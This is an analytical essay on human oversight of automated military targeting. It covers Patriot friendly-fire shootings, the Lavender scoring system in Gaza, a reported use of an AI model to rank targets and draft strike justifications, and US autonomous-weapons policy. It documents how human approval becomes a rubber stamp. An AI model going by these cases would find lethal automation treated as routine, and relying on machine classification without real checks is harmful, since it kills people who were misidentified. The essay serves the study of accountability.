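The F/A-18 shooting, which killed White, fits this pattern less well. Confusion about the operating mode was enough to cause it, and the officer at headquarters was not trying to fire. It is also unclear whether he thought the supposed missile was heading for him.

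In the best-known earlier case, the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The ship was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar. Two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

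Unlike the Patriot crew, who believed a wrong classification, the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct information. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. *Machine Failing* describes this finding as one about altitude data, which is narrower than Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

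The Navy and Congress blamed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and so unconsciously ignored or misread evidence that did not fit one. People who think they may die in the next few minutes are presumably more prone to this. Later researchers put more of the blame on information overload and bad displays. Aegis did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out in their heads or on scratch pads by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s after serving on warships in the Vietnam War, had pushed for a display of this rate and ended up screaming at his boss about it.

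Another possible explanation, from a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, is that the computer gave the airliner a new track number and attached its old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have learned, correctly, that the American aircraft was descending. If this is right, fear had little to do with the report that the airliner was descending. Another theory is that somebody misread the airliner's shrinking distance as its altitude, a mistake that stress could more easily explain.

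In both cases, there is better evidence that danger hastened the decision than that it made the operators misjudge what they saw. Both crews believed something was coming at them, which gave them a deadline of one minute in Kuwait and about four in the Gulf, and without that deadline either crew could have looked again. Neither case proves that danger caused the misjudgment, because no similar crew faced the same displays from a safe place.

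### When waiting costs other people's lives

The strongest argument for automatic fire is that it can protect people in a saturation attack, when so many ballistic missiles arrive at once that operators approving each shot could be overwhelmed. Hawley supports a high degree of automation in these conditions, despite the failures he saw with Patriot, and warns that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much. The Defense Science Board agreed that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system and operators trained to trust it. American policy exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review.

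A single missed missile can kill many people. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart, but an operator who spent too long checking could have let the missile through with the same result. In 2003 Patriots killed three friendly airmen and probably stopped nine missiles, any of which could have hit a barracks. On that crude count, automatic fire may well have saved more lives than it took.

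Still, the count doesn't show that the three deaths were necessary to stop the missiles. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles or a working IFF could have saved the Tornado without letting any Iraqi ballistic missiles through. Nine missiles in a month was also not a saturation attack. The board therefore wanted operators to have more control and returning aircraft to have safe corridors, which would protect pilots even when a Patriot crew had no time to think.

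A battery could switch modes with the threat, as a warship's close-in gun does. Operators would normally approve each shot, but let the system fire automatically during a salvo. That seems the best compromise, but the F/A-18 case shows that it can fail if anyone giving orders doesn't know which mode the system is in. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have saved White either, because the system reported a ballistic missile.

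If the battery had no crew on site and its operators sat far away, an apparent anti-radiation missile would directly threaten only equipment, and the army could require the operators to wait for another look. Waiting could still endanger others, because the battery in Kuwait was there mainly to protect ground troops from missile attack, and if it lost its radar, the next ballistic missile might reach them. The army could accept the loss of a radar to avoid killing a friendly crew, provided another battery covered the same troops. Without that cover, waiting would put the troops' lives at risk. The army could write a rule that made this distinction, but the rule would depend on reliable information about neighbouring batteries, which the crew in Kuwait barely had.

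### What changed, and what did not

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. This took the decision away from people who thought they were about to die, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay might have done. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

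The Army also added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was admitting that the system can be wrong. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

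The British inquiry made twelve recommendations, and the senior commander who reviewed it added more. He wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit to warn the crew of every way its IFF could fail. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying these out. These modest measures would have reduced the danger without requiring a Patriot crew to be braver or more patient.

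Much the same thing happened at sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier during operations against the Houthis in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet just after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. According to the Navy's investigation, as reported in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles. IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, but watchstanders believed both were working. They also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed.

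The threat was real, as the carrier's group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The Navy blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the decision firmly enough. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the watch officer responsible gave no order to hold or cease fire. The Navy removed the ship's captain in January 2025, so the mistake at least had consequences for him personally.

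In the latest case, from the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es at about seven in the morning local time on 2 March 2026, during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived, and the cause was still under investigation when CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) appeared the same day. Digi24's *Cum au fost doborâte cele trei avioane americane F-15, considerate invincibile* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired three missiles at them, shortly after an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port. An American official said ground-based defences might also have played a part. If the pilot did fire, the mistake was human and cannot be blamed on a Patriot's automatic mode.

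## Lavender in Gaza: approval in seconds

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide, because a missile seemed to be coming at them. The Israeli intelligence officers who approved people in Gaza for bombing in the autumn of 2023 worked at screens and faced no such threat, but one of them says he spent about 20 seconds on each person.

His claim appears in *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that by their account scored Gaza's residents to identify suspected militants. Lavender did not fire weapons and a person approved each target, so it was nominally a targeting decision-support system with a human in the loop.

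### What six officers described

Before the war, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. Preparing each target was slow because somebody had to confirm the man's rank, find his home and learn when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing. It had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were, so it used Lavender to identify them.

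Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains the likely method in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with him and the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock. Engineers start with data such as phone records, movements and family ties for a small number of confirmed militants, and the software measures how closely everyone else resembles them. This is called positive-unlabelled learning, because the training data includes confirmed militants but no confirmed civilians. Somebody then sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

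A high score therefore means only that a person's data look like a militant's. The officers said people with similar data included police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people using a militant's old phone. In a 2021 book, the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 proposed a similar system and listed frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious. He did not name Lavender, and its exact inputs are not public. If the army used such signs, the war raised people's scores, because displaced people move often and borrow phones, as *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out.

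About two weeks into the war, officers checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. After that, according to the copy of *'Lavender'* (2024) archived in the AI Incident Database, they only had to confirm that a marked person was male, because the military wings have no women. An officer called B. did this by listening to the person's voice. He said he checked dozens of people a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

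Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. Before a strike, someone compared the expected civilian deaths with an allowance. Two sources put this allowance at 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant in the first weeks, and sources said the army several times accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. B. recalled that the figure fell to five after a week, which made it hard to bomb a man whose whole family was at home. He said it later rose again. In the American campaign against Islamic State, General Peter Gersten said, the allowance for a low-level commander was typically zero, and he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15.

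A fixed allowance for civilian deaths also bypasses the weighing that proportionality requires. Killing a new recruit brings a very different military advantage from killing a man who builds rockets, but the same number would apply to both.

### The army's denial

The Israeli military rejected much of this. In its reply to The Guardian, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed expected civilian harm for each strike, not by category.

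Some of this account comes from the military and a former chief rather than from anonymous officers. In November 2023 the military acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said that a system used in the May 2021 Gaza operation had produced 100 targets in a day, compared with the 50 a year the army had produced before. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* links his remark to the Gospel, a system that marks buildings, and notes that he was counting proposed targets, not strikes.

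The best evidence against the denial is a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University; +972 obtained footage and slides. In it, the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army does not try to predict who is a terrorist. But he was talking about 2021, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

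The claims about how officers used Lavender in 2023 rest on anonymous testimony. Four of the six sources gave the figure of 37,000 people marked, but Abraham quotes only B. on the 20-second approvals. The sources also don't entirely agree. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, while others said officers got permission to rely on Lavender about two weeks in. If both are right, officers may have approved its names almost immediately for only a short time. The sources may also have preferred to blame a machine or their superiors for what they had done.

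RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot settle this without access to the systems. Abraham and Szor's documentary about the bombing, which they introduce in *‘NAZA’* (2026), adds more witnesses. They interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, according to a Spanish version of the article, Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026). These soldiers are also anonymous, and Abraham conducted both investigations, so the film is not an independent check on the first investigation.

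### Two hundred and six hours

If officers had approved all 37,000 people at 20 seconds each, the work would have taken about 206 hours, or three working days if split among ten officers.

This is an illustration, because 37,000 is the number of people Lavender had marked at its peak, and nobody has published how many of them officers approved or how many the air force bombed. The 20 seconds covered only the check on the person's sex, and the estimate of civilian deaths came afterwards.

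An error rate of 10 per cent would mean that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people. The rate came from a sample, so it is somewhat uncertain. If officers checked 400 cases, the true rate was probably between 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people.

The larger problem is that the error rate may have risen as the threshold fell. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". If, for example, 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 10 per cent of them are misidentified, the list contains 2,000 errors. If lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people who look less like militants, and 30 per cent of those are misidentified, the total rises to 7,100, nearly one name in five. The officers using the list may still believe it is 90 per cent accurate.

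The 90 per cent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, some of the 90 per cent were civilians too.

The voice check could not catch these errors. According to B., the most common mistake happened when a militant gave his phone to his son, brother or another man, who would also have sounded male.

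### Why nobody says no

The number of targets made careful approval unlikely. By its own count, the army struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that at this scale a human signature on each strike is very little evidence of who is being killed. His argument identifies a real problem with the law, which examines attacks one at a time. An officer who approves one man on evidence that is right nine times in ten might defend the decision as reasonable. When the army approves tens of thousands of people on that evidence, it can predict that thousands of them will be the wrong people, but no officer has to account for those thousands when approving a single target.

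More time alone would not have helped much, because the officers were not required to look at the intelligence behind a score. An officer who sees only a name and a number learns nothing new by looking at them longer.

Officers were also under pressure to produce targets, and refusing a name made the shortage worse. B. remembered his superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Another officer said that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative. The pressure may have started at the top. Ben Daniel cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?"

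An officer risked nothing by approving a name. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said, so no one was held responsible for any particular mistake. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, a hostile Turkish summary of Ben Daniel's article, reports that by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks. It adds that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone killed after Lavender marked them. If that is true, an officer would almost never learn that he had approved the wrong man.

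B. gave a more personal reason for relying on the software, which was that he and his colleagues had all lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." This resembles the argument that machines may spare people whom angry soldiers would kill, and he may have been right about angry soldiers. But by his own account, the machine's coldness also made it easier for him to approve a killing.

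### Experiments on following a machine

Automation bias is an obvious explanation for what the officers described, but experiments support it only partly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust its advice, while people who knew a little tended to follow it too readily. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. If officers behave the same way, a short introduction to a system like Lavender could make them worse at supervising it.

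The newer experiment at West Point is more encouraging, but the cadets examined the aircraft and gave their own answer before they received advice, so they had an opinion to defend. The officers using Lavender reportedly started with the machine's answer and never formed their own. The cadets' resistance to bad advice may have depended on having their own evidence, which the officers lacked. The cadets also had no commander pressing them to identify more aircraft as enemy.

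### Measuring what the officer adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how empty an approval is. Let Y be the machine's classification of a person as a target or not, and Z the outcome, attack or no attack. The human's share of causal responsibility is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is certain and one bit if it is as uncertain as a coin toss. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the attack once we know what the machine recommended. In this model only the person's choice can account for that remainder, so the fraction gives the person's share.

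If an officer always approves the machine's recommendation Y, the outcome Z is identical to Y. Knowing Y is then enough to know Z, so H(Z|Y) and the officer's responsibility are both zero.

Suppose software marks 2 per cent of a population, slightly more than the 1.6 per cent that 37,000 people make up in a population of 2.3 million. An officer who approves everyone marked, and nobody else, scores zero. If he rejects one marked person in ten, he scores about 7 per cent, and if he rejects half, about 25 per cent. These scores are calculated over the whole population, including the people the software did not mark. If they were calculated over only the marked people and he approved every one, H(Z) would also be zero and the fraction would be undefined.

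B.'s voice check would raise his score slightly above zero, because he presumably rejected a few women, but his score among the men would still be zero.

Douer and Meyer also calculated that a perfectly rational operator would defer to a machine that is better at the task. In their main example, the human share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets. The result is the same whether the human is in the loop or on the loop, because the model does not include time pressure.

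But the operator's values can make a large difference. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the human share was under 10 per cent when their thresholds for attacking were similar, and 40 or 50 per cent when the thresholds differed more than tenfold. An officer who dreaded killing a civilian far more than the system's designers did would therefore overrule the system more often, even though it recognised targets better than he did.

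The measure captures how much the operator influences the outcome, not how good his judgement is, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin for each person would score 100 per cent. A low score is not a failing on his part if the machine is nearly always right. But it does mean that his approval is a weak safeguard, and Douer and Meyer warn that he may still take the legal blame for an outcome he barely influenced.

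### Iran in 2026

American forces used Maven to prepare targets for the strikes on Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said publicly that people still decided what to attack. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

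An American missile strike also hit the school in Minab. Counts of the dead vary; Iranian and UN officials give at least 168. The building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, it was walled off from the compound some time between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The explanation for the strike comes mostly from people who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to reporters. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, reportedly using seven-year-old imagery. American procedure includes a separate, optional check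 on the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

Bloomberg's sources added that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed the rush to finish the target list and cuts to staff who work on protecting civilians. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports this account and the reply from Palantir, Maven's maker, that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. After the strike, the company reportedly built tools to look for such flaws.

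An earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), blamed people alone. Former officials told Albergotti that the compound had probably been on an American target list for a long time and that analysts had missed the changes. They thought AI might have prevented the strike by comparing new images with old ones.

The two accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and others may then have assumed that the software would detect the error. That would be the kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not detect. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that there is no public evidence that AI chose the school by itself. There is also no public evidence that a slower human process using the same database would have spared it. A UN-backed fact-finding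 mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but no court has ruled on it.

### What an approval rule would have to specify

An order requiring only that a human approve each strike would have permitted everything B. described. A stricter rule would have to specify what the human must do to approve one.

Limits on approval could start with a minimum review time, perhaps ten minutes for a planned attack on a person or building. This would not guarantee attention, since an officer could wait without checking anything, but it would stop him from approving targets faster than anyone could check them.

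He would also need evidence beyond what the software had used. This is probably the most important requirement, because the reviewers in Minab may have had plenty of time over the years and still worked from the same stale record. For a building, the evidence could be a recent image and a search of public maps and websites. For a person, it should be able to reveal the system's known mistakes. With Lavender, that would have meant confirming who was carrying the phone that week. The output of a second program trained on the same data would not count as separate evidence.

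A cap on the number of cases per shift would limit fatigue and make it harder for commanders to demand more targets. With a ten-minute minimum per case, an officer who reached a cap of 30 would spend at least five hours a shift on reviews. Refusals should count towards the cap so that officers don't get extra work for refusing.

Before the strike, the officer should write down his reasons under his own name, including the separate evidence and what would have changed his mind. Investigators could then compare those reasons with what the strike hit. Officers would soon develop stock phrases, so someone would have to read a sample of the entries and send back those that could describe anybody.

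Commanders should also track how often each officer refuses. If one name in ten is wrong, there is about a 4 per cent chance that a shift of 30 names contains no errors. An officer who goes ten such shifts without a refusal is almost certainly not checking. The refusal rate should not become a quota, because officers could meet it by rejecting people at random, and a more accurate system should lead to fewer refusals. Supervisors could instead add some false cases to the queue and see who catches them, as airports do with baggage screeners, provided that no planted name can be passed on for a strike.

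Changing the threshold should require a new accuracy check, and the person who approves targets should not report to someone who needs more targets. These measures would not fix a bad policy on civilian deaths. An officer could spend ten minutes carefully confirming that a man was a junior militant and then, under the reported allowance, approve a bomb expected to kill 20 civilians.

### What the rule costs in speed

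One objection is that an army at war has no time for such delays. Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, presents Lavender as an inevitable part of the conflict. As Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises her case, Israel had to work quickly because Hamas held more than 240 hostages, allies were pressing for a shorter campaign, and enemies threatened it on several other fronts. She argues that without automation, the army might have fallen back on less precise methods. One of Abraham's sources said more bluntly that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target".

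But the approvals need less time than this suggests. The army's 15,000 targets in 35 days average about 430 a day. At ten minutes each, a day's targets would take about 71 hours to review, which 15 officers could do within the cap. The United States' 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran would have needed about 34 officers. Staff could have reviewed fixed sites, such as the compound in Minab, weeks before the war.

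These figures leave out the work of collecting the separate evidence, which takes longer than reading it. If that took two hours per target, the Israeli army would have needed about 860 hours a day, or more than a hundred people on eight-hour shifts. For a large intelligence service, this would be expensive but probably possible. If the army couldn't find enough people, it would have to attack fewer targets. Some militants would then live longer and might kill soldiers or civilians, which is a drawback of the rule.

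Somebody could also have checked the names of the men Lavender marked while the army tracked them and waited for them to go home, often at night. They were not fleeting targets in the usual sense, since a man who went home one night would probably do so again within days. Neustein's warning about cruder methods doesn't count against the rule either, because the army could still use software to search its intelligence, as long as it checked the results before bombing anyone.

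Some decisions can't wait ten minutes, such as stopping an incoming missile or helping a platoon under fire. The rule would need an exception for them. Commanders under pressure would try to widen that exception, so it should apply only when the target puts a named person in immediate danger. A strike on a junior militant at home with his family at night would rarely qualify.

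## US Directive 3000.09 and supplier contracts: what human judgement requires

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. The governing text is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of its safeguards apply before battle, through design, testing and approval by senior officials. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to hold the department to a stricter limit by contract, and the department cancelled the company's contracts.

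### What the phrase requires

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate" levels of judgement over the use of force. It does not require a separate judgement about each target. A commander who chooses a type of target, an area and a period, and then launches the weapon, has exercised judgement over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the mission.

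The glossary supports this reading. It defines autonomous weapons to include both those a supervisor can override (with a human "on the loop") and those nobody can (with the human "out of the loop"). The directive bans neither, so either is allowed with the right approvals. The military lawyer Geoffrey Corn, in *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), describes the policy as requiring some human involvement in the targeting loop, which is correct only if launching the weapon counts as involvement.

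American officials avoided the word "control" because, according to Firlej and Taeihagh, they considered it misleading and too restrictive, since it might imply that the weapon needs constant human input. At the Geneva treaty talks, the American delegation argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any. B., the Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval for Lavender, fits that description. His case shows that approval can be empty, but it doesn't show that a weapon is safer without it. A commander who launches a weapon against a class of targets may know even less about what it will hit than B. knew about the men he approved.

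### Who has to approve the weapon

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding, when the weapons become available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

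Before development, senior defence officials check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need test results from realistic conditions, a completed legal review, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon must be approved again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

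Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this senior review. So are the supervised defensive weapons described earlier, which protect bases and vehicles by attacking equipment, and weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as electronic jamming, against equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing and an ordinary legal review. A commander needs senior approval to use one outside its exempt category, for example to let a base's anti-missile gun select people as targets.

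The directive excludes some systems, including mines, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who then ran the responsible Pentagon office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies cover cyber systems. The directive probably also excludes Maven as a non-weapon system, at least when it runs separately from any weapon. If so, a program central to striking 1,000 targets in a day needed less review under this directive than a new type of autonomous missile would.

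In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The armed service must still test the weapon, allow for human judgement and obey the law of war, but the senior officials no longer check whether it has done so.

The 2023 edition made the process clearer but hardly stricter. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, a list of ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of these weapons. As of 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch reports that an official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 would not say whether any had done so since. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the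 review is demanding or whether hardly any weapons have to undergo it.

### Testing, and the duty to stop

The directive requires every weapon it covers to undergo hardware and software tests, and trials in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Software changes made after the first operational tests require more testing, in case they have weakened a safety feature.

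The directive lists many possible causes of failure, including human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. But it asks the services only to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and specifies that this does not mean "never engaging targets". It gives no figure, so somebody must decide whether a weapon that picks the wrong target once in a hundred attacks is acceptable. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds.

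The directive's most concrete rule is that a weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else to stop or obtain further operator input. Engineers can code this rule more easily than anything else in the directive, because a clock and a navigation system supply most of the data it requires. When a weapon stops, the army misses only one target. But a weapon that has lost its radio link can't obtain input, so it has to stop, and a weapon whose navigation an enemy has jammed may not detect that it has left the area.

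### A munition that hunts radars for two hours

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a circling missile like the Harpy, to destroy air-defence radars in a set area for two hours.

The operator's orders affect which rules apply to a radar-seeking missile. If he has selected the radars of one particular battery, they count as a "specific target group" under the directive, and the missile is semi-autonomous as long as the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only those radars. If he has ordered it to attack any radar of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a model is a type of target rather than a specific group. A missile built for both uses needs the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the department should update its definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous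 weapons" means.

Even if this missile searches for targets by model and has passed both reviews, it might still strike something the commander did not want to hit. Who should be held responsible depends on how that happened.

If the missile hits a radar ten minutes after its two-hour limit, the design has failed. The service that developed it had a duty to make it stop on time, and three senior officials accepted that it would. The commander is at fault only if he entered the wrong limits or knew about the defect.

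If the weapon dives on an airport's radar inside the area and within the two hours, it has complied with the rule on time and place, but the rule hasn't prevented the strike. Investigators would have to ask whether anyone had tested the seeker against civilian radars that give off similar signals, and whether the commander had looked for an airport on the map. The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. A commander who overlooked an airport would struggle to show that he had met that requirement.

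The hardest case is one in which an enemy crew drives its radar into a school playground ninety minutes after the missile's launch. The missile attacks the kind of target it was built to attack, and children die. Perhaps nobody has breached a duty, since the commander may have checked the area properly before launch and the testers may have done good work. A pilot might have seen the school and turned away, but the directive doesn't require anyone to be watching. A twenty-minute limit would have left much less time for the area to change, so the commander's choice of two hours deserves as much scrutiny as the missile's software.

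All these duties bind people and offices inside the department. The directive sets no penalties and no rule for dividing blame among the commander, the service and the officials who approved the weapon. Any punishment would have to come from other rules, such as military law.

### Corn's case for checking before the war

Corn thinks the law should concentrate on this earlier stage. He calls the soldier an autonomous weapon system because soldiers reason for themselves. Training cannot reproduce every combat situation or rule out every crime, but armies may still send soldiers to fight because training and responsible command make it likely that they will obey the law.

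Corn proposes a similar standard for machines. An army should field an autonomous weapon only when it can validate that the weapon will comply with the law about as reliably as a soldier would, or more so. Developers and military buyers have to demand from the start that a missile be able to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, because it is too late to add that ability at the moment of firing. Corn considers a complete ban unrealistic because commanders will always want weapons that spare their own troops.

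A weapon does not need a soldier's judgement if the things it fires at are almost always military targets. Phalanx, the gun that defends American warships, can't tell an enemy from a friend or a civilian, but it fires at fast, low-flying objects heading for a ship at sea, and those are almost always missiles. An anti-personnel mine can't tell people apart either, and many states have banned it because the people who step on it may well be civilians.

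One objection is that tests cannot reproduce every battlefield condition. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in a thousand attacks, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy has good reason to create different ones. The Patriot air defence system had been in service for nearly twenty years when its software classified a descending Tornado jet as a missile.

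Corn can reply that soldiers also meet situations they never trained for, but people share much knowledge that nobody needs to test. A sergeant doesn't check whether a recruit can tell a playground from a military base. A machine may succeed in thousands of trials and still fail in a case that a child would get right. A soldier also has something to lose if he commits a crime, which is partly why his commander can trust him. A test programme for machines has to make up for their lack of both this shared knowledge and this deterrent.

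Validation therefore works best when the army also limits where the weapon may go. Three thousand trials could be a fair sample of what a missile will meet in two hours over open water, but not of what it would meet over a city. Corn's comparison of the ship's gun with the mine also suggests this.

### Still policy, with faster approvals around it

The 2023 edition of the directive appears to be in force unchanged. GlobalSpec, which catalogues technical standards, lists editions from 2012, 2017 and 2023 and none later, and in July 2026 Tan was still calling on the department to update its definitions. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, described the 2023 text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) as the first major update since 2012.

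Directive 3000.09 remains Pentagon policy, as far as public records show, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would have its own budget and authority over operational tests, but creating it would not by itself make the directive's senior review a legal requirement.

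The bigger change in 2026 was the push for speed. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth started Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November gave the project until 7 January to nominate a commander and until October 2027 to have the command working (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the National Law Review, the project will also try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

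Another Hegseth memo, signed on 28 September, covers weapons that shoot down drones. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials must issue an interim approval, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

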